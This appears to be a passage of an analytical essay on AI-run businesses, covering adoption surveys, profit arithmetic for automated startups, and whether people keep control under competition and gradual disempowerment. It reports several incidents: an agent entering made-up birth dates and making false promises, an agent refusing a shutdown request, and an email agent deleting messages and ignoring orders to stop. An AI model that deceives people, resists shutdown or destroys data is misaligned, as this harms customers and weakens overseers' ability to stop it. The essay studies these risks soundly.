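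Financial results would be better evidence. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* finds little effect on productivity, but it finds that profitability follows a "J-curve", falling before it rises, among companies that have built AI deeply into their processes. A company that holds back may therefore look healthier than its rivals for a while, and competition would hurt it only once the early adopters had recovered. The pattern doesn't prove that AI caused the change in profits, because early adopters may differ from other companies in other respects.

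Critch assumes that the software works before it spreads, but executives who fear falling behind may still hand over work to it before it does. The surveys support the second link, that competition makes firms adopt AI, and suggest that this could happen faster than his story requires.

Executives also have reasons to hold back. Tech Observer's *78% of Global CEOs Fear AI Failures Could Cost Them Their Jobs* covers a survey of 900 chief executives, of whom 56% thought that competitors had a stronger AI strategy. But the share who were confident about deploying agents at scale fell from 41% to 31% in a year. Dataiku, the software company that commissioned the survey, said that chief executives feared falling behind in 2025 and now fear "being held accountable" for AI (quoted in The National, 2026).

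That fear seems to slow companies down. According to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*, 48% of 1,667 senior executives said in 2026 that agents were acting across their companies' workflows, and 75% said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed such work. Critch allows for this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, noting that competition can also raise standards and probably works differently in different industries.

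### From advice to decisions

These surveys mostly measure whether companies use AI, not whether they let it make decisions. *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says* (Sugue, 2026) describes a more relevant survey of 775 leaders by the Conference Board, a business research group. In that survey, 37% said responsibility for AI-related leadership decisions was unclear or inconsistent. Leaders also have to review growing amounts of AI-generated work.

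Suppose a manager has to approve 200 recommendations from AI software in an eight-hour day. She has 2.4 minutes for each if she does nothing else. She will probably begin to approve most of them unread, and the software will then be making the decisions even though nobody chose to give it that power. The company would have become an AI-run business without the kind of public launch that attracts press coverage.

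Senior managers may be especially likely to hand decisions to AI too early. According to *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026), executives are twice as likely as rank-and-file workers to trust AI. The people with the authority to hand over decisions are therefore more likely to trust AI than many of the people who would see its mistakes first.

Companies sometimes give work back to people after handing it to AI. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time employees. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but it kept the assistant.

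Klarna's reversal shows that companies can reverse automation. Competition for customers can push a firm back toward human workers as well as away from them. But Klarna changed course because the AI's service wasn't good enough, and Critch's story is about what companies do when the AI is good enough. A better test would be a company that brought people back even though the software was cheaper and better.

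Companies don't seem to cut spending much when AI projects fail, either. ITPro's *AI adoption projects keep failing* reports on a survey in which 78% of organisations had seen AI projects fail or get stuck at the pilot stage, while investment kept rising. If companies keep investing in AI after their own projects fail, a few failed AI-run kiosks elsewhere are unlikely to discourage them.

### Many failures and one success

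Automation can also spread without any existing manager handing over decisions. If people start many AI-run companies, most may fail while a few survive, and others can then copy the survivors. This selection can produce good companies even when the average attempt is poor.

Human businesses also fail often, though more slowly. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about a fifth of new American business establishments close within a year, about half within five years and about two-thirds within ten. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 15 losses in Make Me a Million-Bench, because a company can lose money in its first 77 hours and then last for decades.

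AI-run companies might have an advantage because they are easier to copy. A café owner who wants a second café has to find and train another manager, while the owner of a successful agent can copy its instructions, notes and website in minutes and run the copy on the same model. All 15 companies in the test ran on Andon Labs' platform, Pion, and Slashdot reported in September that Andon Labs was opening it to others.

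The average company in Andon Labs' test lost $183. If 2% of such attempts succeed, there are 49 failures for every success, so each success must earn

49 × $183 = $8,967

or about $9,000, to pay for the rest. The figure changes a great deal with the success rate and with the cost of running the model, which Faisal notes that Andon Labs left out. The third column of the table adds $400 to the cost of each failure, the average that Bottleneck Labs paid to run an agent in its own trial.

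| Share of attempts that succeed | Profit needed per success | The same, with $400 in model costs per failure | Chance that 15 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $36,417 | $116,017 | 93% |
| 2% | $8,967 | $28,567 | 74% |
| 10% | $1,647 | $5,247 | 21% |
| 20% | $732 | $2,332 | 4% |

Fifteen losses are only weak evidence against rare successes, as the last column shows. If one company in 50 could make a profit, a test of this size would usually find none. Even with a success rate of 10%, all 15 would fail about one time in five. The result is strong evidence only against success rates of about 20% or more, at least for companies judged after three days.

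A profit of $9,000 may be hard to earn from a small idea. Rescheck Desk, which sold energy reports to builders, charged $79 on average. If it cut its costs enough to keep $20 of that, it would need about 450 customers to pay for 49 failures. A hundred copies of the company would look for the same builders and bid against each other for the same Google ads.

Rivals can copy a success too. Suppose a company makes $300 a month for two months before someone else's agent finds its website and offers the same service for less. The owner has earned $600, enough to pay for about three failures. Cheap copying spreads a good idea faster but leaves less of the profit to whoever found it. Customers gain from the lower prices, as they do in the early part of Critch's story.

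A company can also succeed by luck. If 1,000 identical companies are each expected to lose a little money, a few will still end up ahead by chance, and copies of those few can be expected to lose money like the rest. An owner would have to run a successful company several more times before knowing whether it was worth copying.

Demand may also shrink as automation spreads, because workers who lose their wages buy less. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap*, each firm counts its own savings from automation but ignores most of the spending its former workers cut. Firms then automate so much that owners as well as workers would be better off with less automation. But the effect may be too small to detect if displaced workers find new jobs quickly enough.

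The $183 is only the owner's loss. According to Faisal, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Someone who started 50 companies like this might disappoint many customers before finding one that worked. Selection would also favour dishonest methods if they made money and nobody punished them.

### How fast companies can change

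Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that the pace of this transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI's abilities improve. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They think such delays could be shortened and ask how institutions could test drugs faster. Two of them argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention.

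Executives report delays from governance and compliance, which fits this view. The gap between simulated and real businesses fits it too, since Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. On their account, even if an agent could run a vending machine perfectly, most companies would still need years to reorganise.

Petersson expects companies without staff to undercut established ones, and thinks slow companies may not get those years. A new company doesn't need to persuade old departments to change, so the inertia that Kapoor and colleagues describe could give it an advantage. He expects chief operating officers to keep their jobs but have few colleagues.

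Petersson also accepts that regulation and physical work will slow AI down, which is why he expects health care to take longer than retail. He joked that Andon Labs has yet to find a software interface for a coffee maker. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many of these obstacles a new company can avoid. So far, the new companies have had trouble with sign-up forms, terms of service and finding customers, which supports the view of Kapoor and colleagues. But if even one firm without staff took a large share of a market from established competitors, that would be strong evidence for Petersson's view.

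In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), Ihor Kendiukhov argues that writers about artificial superintelligence (ASI) usually assume people will defend themselves fairly competently. He thinks an AI only slightly better than people at the relevant work could cause a catastrophe if people ignored warnings, openly helped it or left out a safety technique because it raised costs by 2%. He regards Critch's essay as a partial forerunner, but the AIs in his scenarios could have goals that anyone would recognise as bad.

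Kendiukhov's evidence is a list of embarrassing accidents. At OpenAI, a programming error reversed the signal used to train a model to give good answers, and the model learned to write the most sexually explicit text it could while the team slept. These accidents show that skilled people make basic mistakes with AI, but the mistakes were fixable, so they are weak evidence that society would fail to respond to a real disaster.

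AI that is plainly worse than people can also do damage if companies trust it too early. For example, an insurer might replace its claims staff with software that wrongly rejects one valid claim in 20. The insurer would save on wages and payouts, so its accounts would improve while its customers lost money. Competition could then push other insurers to do the same until customers left or a regulator stepped in. In that case, the software's lack of skill wouldn't delay the harm, because the insurer wouldn't pay for the mistakes.

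One reader of Kendiukhov's essay replied that less capable AI is less likely to cause a disaster that kills everyone. Severe damage might also stop AI development by disrupting chip factories and research laboratories. Another reader hoped that a near miss would make organisations more careful. Both replies concern extinction and don't address harm to the insurer's customers.

### What it costs to stop

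People have stayed in control of the real AI-run businesses so far, including the Wall Street Journal's vending machine and the café in Stockholm. Bottleneck Labs voided its agents' invoices and disabled their accounts. After its earlier trial, it wrote that it hadn't been impressed enough to let the agent run for longer than 24 hours.

An agent's consent didn't matter in any of these cases. Before the Fortune conference, a member of the magazine's staff asked Andon Labs' purchasing agent, Vendo, to shut down and hand control to a human, and Vendo refused. The refusal is less alarming than it sounds, because staff had also sent Vendo a forged letter on hotel paper, and an agent that shut down for any customer who asked would be useless. It matters more whether the operator can stop the agent, and Andon Labs presumably could.

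The dismissal at Andon Market is less simple, because people prompted Luna's recommendation as well as reviewing it. Stan points out that the safety came from the employment arrangement, in which Andon Labs was the legal employer. A laboratory with one shop can read through an agent's decisions like this, but a chain with 10,000 shops might automate to avoid paying people to do it.

None of these interventions cost much, because the businesses were losing money and nobody needed them. If an automated distributor earned $1 million a day and supplied 500 supermarkets, stopping it for five days would cost its owner $5 million and leave shelves empty. We would expect the owner of a failing kiosk to switch it off whether or not people could ever stop such a distributor, so the kiosks are very weak evidence about whether people will keep control of AI-run businesses.

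Large companies may already be slower to act than the laboratories. Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) found that most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause their use of AI if it went over budget. In the previous quarter's survey, *North American CFOs express concerns about AI governance and risk management* (Deloitte, 2026), finance chiefs were most concerned about uncertain costs, transparency and managing risks. Deloitte (2026) also reports that 59% named the pressure to deploy AI quickly while managing its risks as their main difficulty in setting up AI governance.

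A delay of several days probably comes from approvals and contracts rather than resistance by the AI, but it would still matter in an emergency. Kendiukhov describes how a director of alignment at Meta, whose job is to make AI do what people intend, connected an agent to her email and saw it start deleting messages. It didn't stop when she told it to, so she had to run to her computer to halt it. She had to stop only one agent on one computer, but a company whose systems depend on each other might have to stop many at once. Critch suggests that such dependence tends to grow, because people often patch problems in a tightly connected system by adding more connections.

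### Losing influence without losing the switch

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI refused to stop. They start from the fact that the economy, the state and culture serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This dependence is part of why votes, strikes and boycotts have force.

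If AI can replace people in more and more of these roles, there will be less need for people, and their influence may shrink as a result. People can't use strikes to pressure a company that has no workers. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to citizens, as sometimes happens in countries that depend on oil revenue. These changes can also reinforce each other. For instance, automated companies can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for voters to restrain them.

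This argument gives a different reason why the shutdowns of failing shops aren't very reassuring. People might keep the legal right and the technical means to stop an automated company but lose the political power to make anyone use them. Better evidence would be whether workers' share of national income falls as AI spreads, and whether governments still respond to citizens who no longer pay much tax.

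Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to the paper on LessWrong. He doubted that this kind of failure was plausible if developers could make each AI do what its designers intended without much extra cost. He was more worried that a small group of people might use AI to seize power. His reply resembles Christiano's objection to Critch, that an AI that really served its owners would not let them lose out in this way.

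Greenblatt's answer is more convincing for people who own companies than for people who only work in them. A worker with no shares could lose her wages and her bargaining power, and would then depend on her vote or on the owners' generosity. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that her vote would keep its influence. But Greenblatt's position is easier to defend if governments use AI advisers that serve all their citizens.

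The disagreement also affects how reassuring it is when companies go back to using people. Klarna could bring people back because many people still had customer service experience. After 20 years of automation, a company trying to do the same might find that nobody had learned the job.
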